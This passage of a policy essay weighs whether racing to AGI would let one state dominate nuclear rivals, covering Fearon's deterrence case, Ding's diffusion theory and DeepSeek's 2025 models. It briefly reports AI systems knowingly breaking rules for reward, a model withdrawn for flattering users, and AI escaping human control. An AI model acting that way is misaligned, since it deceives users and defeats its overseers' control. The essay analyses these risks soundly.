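"Certain" is too strong if the argument rests on complexity alone. Proofs of this kind usually concern exact answers to the hardest versions of a problem, and computers often find good approximate answers to problems that are intractable in general, such as planning delivery routes. The argument from missing information is stronger, because no computer, however powerful, can work out where a submarine is from sounds that no sensor picked up. A defender can also deliberately arrange its forces to make the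 attacker's problem harder to solve.

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do, but the war also suggests how hard mobile missiles are to destroy. Iraq fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers, and coalition aircraft hunted the launchers with full control of the air. Aircrews reported destroying about 80, but a postwar survey commissioned by the US Air Force could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Many of the targets had been decoys, or vehicles such as fuel trucks that looked like launchers on a screen.

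Sensors have improved enormously since 1991, but AI can also help the side that is hiding. *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz's (2025) review of Geist's book, highlights Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", AI systems that would confuse an enemy's picture of the battlefield. An AGI race might therefore leave the hiding side with as large an advantage as it has now.

Strategists don't all agree with Geist. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, recommends his book as essential reading for people discussing AI and war. But the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued since 2006, without assuming AGI, that accurate missiles and better sensors are making nuclear forces easier to destroy. If they are right, there is less reason to share Fearon's confidence in secure retaliation.

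### What an attacker would need to know

A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how much depends on reliability. Suppose that a country keeps its nuclear weapons at 300 sites, that an attacker must destroy every site, and that success at one is independent of success at the others.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 300 | Average number of survivors | Trials without a failure to be 95% sure of that reliability |
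|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 5% | 3 | about 300 |
| 99.9% | about 74% | 0.3 | about 3,000 |
| 99.99% | about 97% | 0.03 | about 30,000 |

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of about 300 targets would almost certainly fail to destroy them all. About three would survive, and if one was a submarine, it might carry enough warheads to hit dozens of cities. With a 99.99% chance against each target, the attacker would almost certainly succeed. No law of physics rules out that level of reliability, and an advocate of racing to AGI could reasonably argue that a superintelligence might achieve it. A lot therefore depends on whether the attacker could know that it had reached that level.

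Fearon thinks the first state to build AGI could not dominate a nuclear-armed rival, because nobody can test a first strike. An attacker could fire thousands of missiles at practice targets, but these would not move and hide as a frightened rival's forces would. It could rehearse part of the search by following the rival's submarines for months in peacetime. It would then learn how well it could follow the submarines it had found, but little about any it had missed, unless spies supplied a separate count.

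Governments sometimes trust weapons they no longer test. The United States has not exploded a nuclear warhead since 1992, and relies on simulations and component tests to certify its stockpile. But it can check those simulations against more than 1,000 earlier explosions, and a warhead does not try to deceive the people studying it. Fearon accepts that AGI might improve military simulations, but worries that without real strikes to compare them with, it would be very hard to tell whether the new forecasts were better or just misleading.

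The assumption that strikes fail independently matters as much as their reliability. Failures might come together, for example because every strike relied on the same faulty intelligence. In the extreme case, all 300 strikes succeed or fail together. If each has a 99% chance of success, the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying everything, compared with 5% if failures are independent. The average number of surviving targets is still three, but only because there is a 1% chance that all 300 survive and retaliate. A leader would face a small chance of losing almost the whole country instead of the near-certainty of losing some cities. That chance would be very hard to estimate, because it would come from a mistake the planners did not know they had made.

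The links between targets could also hurt the attacker. If one base detected the attack and raised the alarm, the others might launch before the attacker's missiles reached them.

Kennedy faced a similar choice during the Berlin crisis of 1961, when his aides outlined a surprise strike on the Soviet Union, which then had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. They thought the strike had a good chance of working but could not rule out that a surviving Soviet weapon would hit an American city, and Kennedy did not order it. This supports Fearon, although Kennedy did not believe that waiting would mean permanent subjection. A leader who believed that might accept much worse odds.

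### Perfect defence, and the time it takes to adapt

A missile shield would have to be almost perfect to cancel a rival's deterrent, since a few warheads would be enough to destroy several cities. Fearon thinks the physics and engineering are even less favourable for a shield than for a disarming strike. Some modern missiles can change course unpredictably in flight, and an attacker can add decoys for much less than it costs the defender to deal with them. A near-perfect shield would also push rivals towards other ways of delivering nuclear weapons.

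A nuclear-armed rival would probably respond, as the United States did to Moscow's missile shield in the 1960s. Fearon notes that American missile defences, and the United States' withdrawal from the treaty limiting them, seem to have helped prompt Russia to develop weapons that can avoid such defences. China's arsenal grew from roughly 300 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, and analysts commonly cite fear of American defences and precision weapons as one reason.

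These responses took years, and Fearon says that his argument does not depend critically on how soon AGI arrives. A believer in an intelligence explosion should challenge him on this, because if weapons research sped up as much as Aschenbrenner expects, the leader might have its new weapons before its rival had adapted to them.

Fearon's partial answer is that the leader would face delays too. Its AI could design a drone swarm in an afternoon, but people would still have to build the factories, and officers would have to work out how to use the drones. A rival can also take some defensive steps quickly, such as sending more submarines to sea and scattering its mobile launchers. The United States took its bombers off round-the-clock alert in 1991 and could put them back on it. A country with only a few weapons, all kept at known sites, would have fewer options. Fearon's argument therefore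 applies better to the United States, Russia and probably China than to a small or new nuclear power.

### What nuclear weapons would not protect

Fearon accepts that a state with AGI could do well against countries without nuclear weapons, and could sometimes take territory that a nuclear state does not consider vital. He notes that Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. If China had better AI than the United States, it might be able to disable American bases at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon doesn't count such gains as dominance, because other new weapons have produced similar ones, but they could still do serious harm to Taiwan.

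A nuclear state can also fall without a war. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 while it still had tens of thousands of warheads. They had protected it from invasion, but they could not fix its failing economy or keep its republics from leaving. Its collapse suggests that nuclear weapons are poor protection against a rival's explosive economic growth, or against tools that could influence a country's politics from within. The case does not show that a state with AGI could topple a rival whenever it liked, because the United States did not bring about the Soviet collapse at will.

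Fearon briefly considers political tools. He writes that if AGI could make large majorities believe whatever its owner wanted, little could be done against it. But he finds this fanciful, and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead of obedience. Rendall and colleagues cite some newer, less reassuring evidence, a 2026 preprint by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues titled *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. Still, an AI that is more persuasive than a human expert is far from able to control a nation's opinions, especially when rival governments and parties have persuasive AI too.

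### Arguing about something nobody can imagine

Fearon calls one way of arguing about AGI "Calvinball," after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If a debater may assume that AGI has any power physics allows, then AGI could overcome every countermeasure, and no policy could protect anyone. The only rational course would be to destroy all AI research everywhere at once. Fearon adds that racing to build AGI would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers.

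He proposes asking instead what a superintelligence could not do. It could not travel faster than light. If a general chose between attacks by tossing a coin in private, it could not predict his choice before he gave the order. It could not predict with certainty whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, because too much depends on events that nobody can observe. It could not make thousands of people and firms reorganise their work overnight, however good its plan.

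Rendall and colleagues argue that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They add, as others have, that humans wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. A gorilla's list of human limits would not have allowed for rifles. Fearon's list of limits is better grounded, since it comes partly from physics and mathematics. The objection applies more strongly to his specific countermeasures, such as decoys and stricter isolation of command systems, because they depend on what people can think of today.

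But the gorilla comparison does not support the case for racing. If nobody can guess what a superintelligence could do, Aschenbrenner cannot know that it would overpower China, and Rendall and colleagues do not claim that he can. They warn that the United States might lose the race, that the competition might cause a war, and that humans might lose control of AI altogether. They think losing control could be by far the worst of these dangers.

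Fearon's chapter is weakest on the danger that AI systems might become threats in their own right, a subject on which he says he has no considered views. The omission matters because deterrence works on governments that fear for their cities. An AI that had escaped human control might have no cities to lose, so missile submarines would give it no obvious reason to hold back. To support their concern about this danger, Rendall and colleagues cite the reports that METR and OpenAI published in August 2026 on the Hugging Face hack as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. They also mention the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 40% of respondents saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. These forecasts are only informed opinion, but Fearon offers no competing estimate.

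A year earlier, in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had argued that a race would raise the risk of catastrophe by leaving less time for safety research and making nuclear war more likely. They also doubted that the winner could completely dominate the losers, partly because spies might soon steal whatever had given it the lead. Fearon's chapter strengthens their case because it implies that a government that raced would risk losing control of AI for an advantage that would not let it dominate its main rival.

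### When leaders believe otherwise

Even if Fearon is right about what AGI can do, governments might still go to war over it. Mueller says a race would lead to war only if it made some leader more interested in using force and that leader decided force was worth the risk. Both depend on what leaders expect of AGI. He thinks the most relevant route to war is an attack meant to stop a rival's AI programme in time, though he does not predict one. In July 2025 he and three RAND colleagues published "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't".

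Soviet leaders were in a similar position in the early 1980s, when they feared a surprise American nuclear attack. The KGB ran a computer model that scored Soviet power against a fixed American score of 100, and the falling Soviet score added to the alarm in Moscow. Washington was not planning an attack, and the Soviet leaders did not launch one. Their fear made the period more dangerous, but the episode also shows that leaders can believe for years that they are losing ground without risking a first strike.

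Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely for similar reasons. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike and so has a reason to strike first. Rendall and colleagues add that a weaker state might try to protect itself by automating its nuclear decisions. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand", a system for ordering retaliation even if an attack had killed its leaders. Geist argues similarly in his book that AI could greatly affect deterrence even if retaliatory forces stay safe.

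Horowitz (2026), a political scientist and one of the editors of the RAND and Penn volume, finds that the surer nuclear-armed states are of their ability to retaliate, the less likely they seem to be to adopt AI in ways that could speed up escalation. He is cautious about this because the age of AI is still young. If he is right, persuading governments of Fearon's argument would itself make the world a little safer, and confident public talk of AGI ending the nuclear stalemate would make it less safe.

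### Whether a faster race is a safer one

In her volume with colleagues, Kreps argues for getting through the uncertain period before AGI quickly, because the longer it lasts, the longer mistaken beliefs can persist. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI arrived, she suggests, it might reduce misunderstanding, because governments could use it to simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. She also imagines rival governments running separate simulations to shared technical standards so that they could compare forecasts.

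Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger, and gives examples of firms cutting corners before any government had joined the race. Outside testers used to get months with some new models, but by 2025 they often got days or weeks. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then withdrew it because it flattered users too much. Brundage also describes a "flash war", in which automated weapons on both sides react to each other before any human can step in, much as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. He argues that the Cold War became fairly stable because the superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to build contacts between their armed forces, whereas AI might change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

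Kreps and Brundage read the Cold War differently. The relative calm after 1962 came partly from clearer knowledge, as Kreps would predict, once satellites let each side count the other's missiles. It also came from things that took time, as Brundage would predict, such as the 1963 hotline and forces that could survive an attack. The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline, and a faster arms race would not have produced it any sooner.

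Kreps and Brundage also seem to have races of different lengths in mind. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, so even a faster race might take a decade. Brundage expects that by the end of 2027, computers will do almost every economically valuable task that can be done on a computer, and do it better and more cheaply than people. Events since they wrote have been closer to his forecast. In 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that AI coding agents had already become crucial to AI engineering, and that this was arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion.

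Kreps's argument also assumes moderate transparency, which a race would tend to reduce. By this she means that governments can observe things like benchmark results and the amount of computing power in use. She concedes that a country that opens up while its rival keeps secrets may end up worse off, and that China might prefer secrecy. Rendall and colleagues think a race would make governments and companies more secretive, which would remove most of the clarity she hopes to gain. Speed might still help if the two governments first agreed to share information. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026 is a small step of that kind, but through it each side would learn about the other's accidents, not how close the other was to AGI.

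## Jeffrey Ding's diffusion theory against the race to superintelligence

Fearon doubts that the first state to build AGI could conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has a more basic doubt about how much being first with a technology adds to a country's power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread new technologies most widely, even when others had invented them. Ding worked on AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the AI-risk community's main centres until it closed in 2024.

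### Two accounts of how technology makes a country powerful

Ding rejects the theory that a great power rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries, known as leading sectors. A review published by the Foundation for American Innovation quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who wrote that great powers have become hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". In this theory, most of the benefit comes early, when the pioneer earns large profits because its rivals are still learning to copy it. The usual example is Britain, which invented the machines that transformed cotton spinning. Politicians often reason the same way. In *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), an essay adapted from the book, Ding cites a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping said that "disruptive technological innovation" could change history, and Joe Biden's talk of the need to "own the future".

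Ding thinks this account is wrong about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which are useful across most of an economy but need complementary changes before they bring large gains. A steam-powered factory had one engine that turned a shaft along the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the engine with one large motor, kept the shaft and gained little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest, but they needed new buildings, retrained workers and a reliable power company.

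Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied half the mechanical power in American factories only around 1920. Ding counts more than five decades between the key electrical inventions and a significant change in manufacturing productivity. *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, by ChinaTalk podcast host Schneider and Mercatus Center technologist Mittelsteadt, quotes that passage from Ding to support a policy for spreading AI.

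Ding attributes some countries' greater success at adopting technologies to education. Invention requires some brilliant scientists, but changing how thousands of ordinary firms work requires a great many competent engineers who share the same methods and standards.

If leading sectors determine which country rises, that country should grow fastest soon after the inventions, in the few industries where it leads the world. If diffusion does, the growth should come decades later, across many industries, in the country with the broadest base of engineers.

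### Britain, America and Japan

Ding, drawing on economic historians, argues that iron machinery did more for Britain's rise between about 1780 and 1840 than inventions in textiles, because it was used in many trades. The textile inventions make the period look like a good case for leading sectors. Rival countries had better colleges for training expert scientists and engineers, but Britain had mechanics' institutes, where working people could learn applied mechanics. Historians disagree about how broad the growth was. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that a few industries, notably cotton, produced most of the productivity gains. Peter Temin replied that Britain was also exporting many other manufactured goods, which suggests wider progress. Ding's argument depends on something close to Temin's view.

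His second case is the United States between 1870 and 1914. American companies used machine tools to make interchangeable parts in almost every branch of industry, and the country overtook Britain in productivity even though its companies did not make the most sophisticated machinery. In 1907 the United States had more than twice as much machine horsepower per manufacturing worker as Britain or Germany. Ding credits American land-grant colleges and technical institutes, as well as standards such as those for screw threads, which let a bolt from one factory fit a nut from another.

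Chemistry followed a similar pattern. German companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes, but American universities taught chemical engineering as a general skill, and their graduates could use much the same methods to refine oil, make glass or process food. A *New Yorker* writer quoted by the publisher of Ding's book reports that American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the four industries usually credited with America's rise.

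America had other advantages, though. By 1900 it had nearly twice Britain's population, a huge domestic market and plenty of coal, iron and oil. High wages gave factory owners a reason to buy machines regardless of what the colleges taught. Ding's choice of technology also helps his argument. Electricity is his standard example of a technology whose benefits came slowly, but they came too late to explain how far America had risen by 1914, so he relies on machine tools for that. A critic could object that it is easier to pick the decisive technology after seeing who won.

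The rivalry between the United States and Japan is a better test, because the two accounts predict opposite results. By the late 1980s Japanese companies led the world in consumer electronics and sold about half of all semiconductors. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake their country, but Japan's growth stalled in the 1990s. American productivity growth picked up in the middle of that decade, with large gains in industries that used computers, such as retailing. Schneider and Mittelsteadt, drawing on Ding's work, attribute this to America's ability to train hardware and software engineers and attract more from abroad.

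Japan's case shows that dominating a leading sector is not enough. It is weaker evidence that diffusion decided the outcome, because Japan also had a crash in land and share prices, a decade of bad bank loans and a workforce that began to shrink. The strongest evidence against Ding would be a large country that spread a new technology widely, had plenty of engineers and still lost ground to a rival of similar size whose strength lay in a few pioneering industries. He has studied only three industrial revolutions, so he has had few chances to find such a country.

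### The reply to the race argument

If AI behaves like electricity, the first country to build the best model gains little until its companies and public bodies have learned to use it, which Ding expects to take decades. He also thinks no country can keep a fundamental technology to itself for long. He would therefore put less effort into denying chips and visas to China and more into community colleges, centres that test new methods for industry, and advisers who help small manufacturers adopt them.

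RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) makes the same reply. According to the paper, people in national security circles imagine a sprint of a few years that ends when one country introduces a discrete AGI capability. The author expects something more like a marathon in adopting AI, and spends most of the paper on a national strategy for it. CNAS had used the marathon comparison two months earlier. Later versions of the argument leave more room for a sprint. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), also for RAND, describes the competition as both a sprint and a marathon, and measures success in the marathon by net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

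Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, and Jim Mitre published "The Real AI Race" in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. In their summary, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, they count five races with China. One is the race to AGI. Three others are to adopt AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to adopt it across the economy, and to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and standards. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which they want both countries to avoid. They warn that the United States could reach the frontier first and still lose the broader contest.

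Kahl and Mitre agree with Ding that adoption matters but disagree about which country is better at it. Ding thinks the United States is well placed. He told the Senate Intelligence Committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023) that China looks far from being a scientific superpower when judged by its capacity to spread technology. In an essay the next year, he wrote that China ranked 83rd in the world on an index of access to information technology, 67 places behind the United States. China had 29 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 in the United States.

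Kahl and Mitre think the United States has a narrow lead in the race to AGI and a far more precarious position in the other races. They note that China installs more industrial robots than any other country and has factories that run around the clock without workers. They also believe that China's policy of civil-military fusion, which obliges companies to share technology with the armed forces, gives it a structural advantage. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) goes further and suggests that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI.

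The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. Ding mostly measures software and skills, where American firms do well, while Kahl and Mitre look at factories, where China does. In 2024 China installed more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, although many of those robots use little AI. The two sides directly contradict each other on the military question. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter ChinAI, Ding cites his forthcoming study, which finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between its military and civilian industries.

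Diffusion theory does not by itself calm a rivalry. An American official who accepted both the theory and the Stimson Center's view would have as much reason for alarm as one who believed Aschenbrenner, though the remedy would be training and investment instead of a crash project.

The theory also changes how one reads the two countries' spending. Brookings contrasts Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. It says the United States would have a decisive advantage if computing power and the race to AGI were all that mattered, but that Chinese policymakers and companies are concentrating more on efficient models and on getting people to use them. An article in War on the Rocks adds that many Chinese data centres built for AI reportedly stand unused, which weakens the case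 for treating Chinese investment as a sign of successful adoption.

Ding's timetable matters most for export controls on chips. The long-term drawbacks listed in ChinAI are that China may develop its own advanced chips sooner and that its suppliers may reorganise so that later controls have no effect. These drawbacks would come too late to matter to someone who expects AI to decide the balance of power by 2028. Anyone who expects the main effects after 2035 has to weigh them, and would also see less benefit in a lead of a year or two.

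### What firms and armed forces have done with AI so far

The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, reported that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to a regular Census Bureau survey. An older version of the survey question, which asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, had shown a rise from under 4% in autumn 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. If the newer figure kept growing by half a point a month, half of American firms would use AI by early 2031. It could happen sooner, because new technologies often spread faster in the middle of their growth.

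AI has spread quickly by that measure. In 1899, 17 years after Edison's New York station opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. But the comparison favors AI, because a firm can count as a user if a single employee asks a chatbot to draft an advertisement. Ding's theory concerns how deeply a technology changes production, which the survey does not measure.

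Software is a better place to look, since programmers took up AI early and their output is easy to count. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools had raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only about 30%, without a matching rise in downloads. MIT Sloan described their work in September 2026 under the title *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

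A gap of that size could arise if coding takes up 36% of the time a team needs to produce a release, and AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The release then takes 77% of the old time, so the team can put out 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56%. Some of the real gap may instead come from extra code that nobody needed. Either way, deciding what to build, checking it and finding users have held back the gains, as Ding would expect.

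AI companies report faster change internally. According to CFR, the typical engineer at Anthropic produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and AI models wrote 80% of the company's code. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they measure code output, which Demirer and his colleagues found to be a poor guide to finished products. AI also spreads more easily at an AI company than almost anywhere else, because the staff know the models well and the product is software.

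The evidence from armed forces is mixed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States has a limited time to set the terms of its competition with China, and claims that a government could field a new capability in autonomous targeting or drone swarms "in weeks, not years". ChinAI traces the claim to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks, and replies that many reports have exaggerated how much AI the drones there use. In *Engines of Power* (2021), Ding and Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, used the history of electricity to argue that general-purpose technologies change armed forces broadly and after long delays. Electricity helped armed forces most through communications, transport and logistics, and the change took decades.

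The Pentagon's Project Maven fits both views. It began in April 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video, and troops had its first tools by the end of that year. An American official publicly confirmed its part in finding targets for air strikes only in February 2024. The Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years and reportedly delivered hundreds. The Pentagon rolled out chatbots much faster. In December 2025 it opened a website, GenAI.mil, that offered one to its roughly three million personnel.

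Kahl and Mitre blame slow procurement, a resistant culture and agencies that do not see new models early enough. Those obstacles matter least for cyber weapons, which are software. The best support for the "weeks" claim is Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. ChinAI calls Mythos a wake-up call but doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders, partly because tests with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found many of Mozilla's systems fairly well protected. This answers the worry that attackers will benefit more, but it does not show that cyber capabilities will spread slowly.

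### When the technology can do the adapting

In all Ding's historical cases, people did the complementary work, such as redesigning factories around electric motors. An AI that could do whatever a capable office worker does might plan a firm's reorganisation itself, write the software that connects it to the firm's old systems and train the staff. It would then speed up its own diffusion, and the decades that earlier technologies took to spread would be a poor guide to how long it would take.

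Aschenbrenner made a version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*. He expects "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that a company could take on much as it hires a person, with little change to its processes. He also thinks companies will adapt to weaker tools so slowly that these stronger systems may arrive first, and the economic effect would then come as a sudden jump. If he is right, slow adoption in 2026 is weak evidence about adoption in 2028, because both he and Ding predict it.

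One reader, whose view of AI had been shaped by Ding's book, told him that his newsletter, ChinAI, did not take seriously the prospect of huge improvements in a short time. Ding concedes in ChinAI that AI might differ from earlier technologies if self-improving systems sped up both its development and its spread. He replies with an experiment at OpenAI, in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. They had to change their own jobs from writing software to designing the environment in which AI agents wrote it and building ways to monitor the agents. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad code. Ding argues that if three experts at an AI company needed that much adjustment, a whole economy or army will need a long time.

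But the experiment also shows that a small group can adjust quickly. OpenAI says the engineers later handed much of the Friday cleaning to the agents. The reply is more convincing for large organisations, which have to negotiate changes among people who may lose their jobs or authority, and better advice from an AI would not remove those conflicts.

Ding also mocks the short timelines. He notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that the company's 2026 paper was about 2028. He says that, in his experience, AGI has been two years away since 2017. This is a fair warning about overconfident forecasters, but a scenario set in 2028 does not necessarily mean that the expected arrival has slipped, and models have improved a great deal since 2017.

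The case against racing has a more serious gap. An intelligence explosion would require AI to take over AI research inside a few companies that adopt new tools faster than anyone else, but not to spread through the whole economy. Ding's history of factories and engineering schools has little bearing on that stage. It becomes relevant again when the leader tries to turn better AI into weapons, growth or political power, since other organisations then have to build and use what the AI has designed.

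Factories are the clearest obstacle at that point. TSMC announced its first advanced chip plant in Arizona in May 2020 and did not start full production there until late 2024. Armed forces would need time for the training that Fearon mentioned and also for procurement, since the Pentagon normally begins planning a budget about two years before it spends the money.

Governments can shorten many of these delays in an emergency. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in the spring of 1941, finished its first B-24 there in autumn 1942 and was making about one an hour in 1944. That is far quicker than the decades Ding has in mind, but it still took about three years, even in wartime and with an aircraft that another company had already designed. AI might greatly shorten the design and planning, and enough robots might shorten the construction, but ordinary factories would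 have to build the first robots. Unless that bottleneck disappears, a delay of a few years between a breakthrough in AI and its full military effect seems more plausible than weeks or decades.

### Observations that would favour each side

Ding's theory implies that the gap between code written and software released will close slowly, as firms change how they work. If AI does the testing, product decisions and user support, releases should catch up within a year or two, without much reorganisation by people. In the example above, if AI also did half of the remaining work 2.8 times as fast, releases would be 78% above their original level instead of 30%.

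Ding's theory would gain support if hospitals, builders and manufacturers using the same models got very different results depending on the skills of their staff. It would lose support if each new generation of AI took less time and fewer specialists to install than the last, and productivity rose quickly in places with few engineers. For armed forces, the relevant measure is the time between a model's release and its routine use by ordinary units. Anthropic's claim holds only if that time falls to weeks for many systems, including some with new hardware.

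People who fear an intelligence explosion would look first for signs of one inside the AI companies. The clearest sign would be progress that kept accelerating while the number of researchers and chips grew no faster than before. Outsiders would have trouble seeing this because the companies hold most of the data. It could also happen while statistics on the wider economy still matched Ding's predictions.

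If Chinese companies kept using weaker models than American companies, but spread them through more factories and raised productivity faster, the result would support Ding's theory that countries rise by spreading new technology through their economies more than by inventing it. It would also refute his forecast that the United States was better prepared to do this than China.

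## DeepSeek's 2025 releases as a test of how long a lead lasts

Unlike Ding, advocates of racing think that being first with AI would greatly increase a country's power if the country keeps its lead long enough to use it. In the winter of 2024–25 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models that both sides took as evidence of how long a lead might last.

Aschenbrenner holds that a front-runner with more chips and better secrecy pulls away, because more computing power produces better models and better models help to build the next ones. If he is right, rivals should take longer to match the leader with each generation of models. On the competing view, AI rewards the fast follower, a competitor that lets others pay for discovery and then quickly copies or adapts it. If that is right, the lag should stay at a few months, and catching up should cost much less than leading. A rival could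 come close once under either view, so the trend in the lag is better evidence than any single release.

### What DeepSeek built

In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 20 January 2025, it released R1, which is V3 with further training in step-by-step reasoning.

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). This design, called a mixture of experts, divides parts of the network into specialised blocks. *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on combining DeepSeek's models, describes a trained router that picks 8 of 256 blocks for each token. DeepSeek's engineers also shrank the data the model holds in memory while processing text, did much of the arithmetic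 with less precise numbers, and arranged the work so that chips kept computing while they exchanged results.

Google had used a mixture of experts for translation in 2020, and DeepSeek had published its own version of the technique in January 2024. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) concludes from this history that V3's architecture was not a sudden development.

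DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, using 2.788 million chip-hours. It calculated the famous cost figure of $5.576 million by assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. The company stated that this covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments.

To make R1, DeepSeek first trained an experimental version called R1-Zero. The company gave V3's base model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and had it try each one 16 times. Training reinforced the attempts that reached the right answer in the right format, with no human examples of good reasoning. As training went on, R1-Zero wrote longer answers and began to check and revise its own work. Its score on AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, so DeepSeek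 built R1 with extra stages of training that used readable examples and rewarded consistent language. A later version of the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), puts the cost of this work at $294,000, on top of the cost of V3.

The same paper compares DeepSeek's models with American ones (percentage correct):

| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
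| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 16.0 | 45.3 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics but fell well behind it on factual knowledge. It was slightly worse at fixing real software bugs than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model without R1's training in reasoning. DeepSeek ran most of these tests itself but took o1's scores from official reports, because o1 was hard to use from mainland China.

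Even the length of the lag is open to argument. R1 came one month after the model it matched, the December 2024 version of o1 shown in the table, but four months after OpenAI's September preview of o1, which showed the method worked. OpenAI had also announced a stronger model, o3, before R1 came out, and released it in April 2025, three months after R1.

### Four readings of the same event

On 29 January 2025, after R1 had contributed to a fall of about 17% in Nvidia's share price, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release strengthened the case for restricting chip sales to China. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year, and that V3 trailed the leading American models by the equivalent of a factor of two in training cost. On those estimates, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as American models from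 a year earlier. He said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $30 million, V3 should have cost a little under $4 million, and DeepSeek reported $5.6 million. He thought V3 performed nearly as well as American models seven to ten months older and was at best on the expected cost trend.

He also pointed to press reports, which he could not be sure of, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips. These would be worth roughly $1 billion, some 180 times the figure in the headlines. If the reports were right, DeepSeek had followed quickly but had spent a lot of money to do so.

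Amodei thought R1 was easy to produce because reasoning training was new, and an extra million dollars still bought large gains. He expected this to end soon, as companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such training. He also expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would need millions of chips. Smugglers might hide $1 billion of chips but not $100 billion, he argued, so well-enforced export controls would decide whether only the United States and its allies had such systems.

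The argument is coherent, and it serves Anthropic's commercial interest, since DeepSeek is a competitor. Like Ding's objections to the controls, it depends heavily on the timetable.

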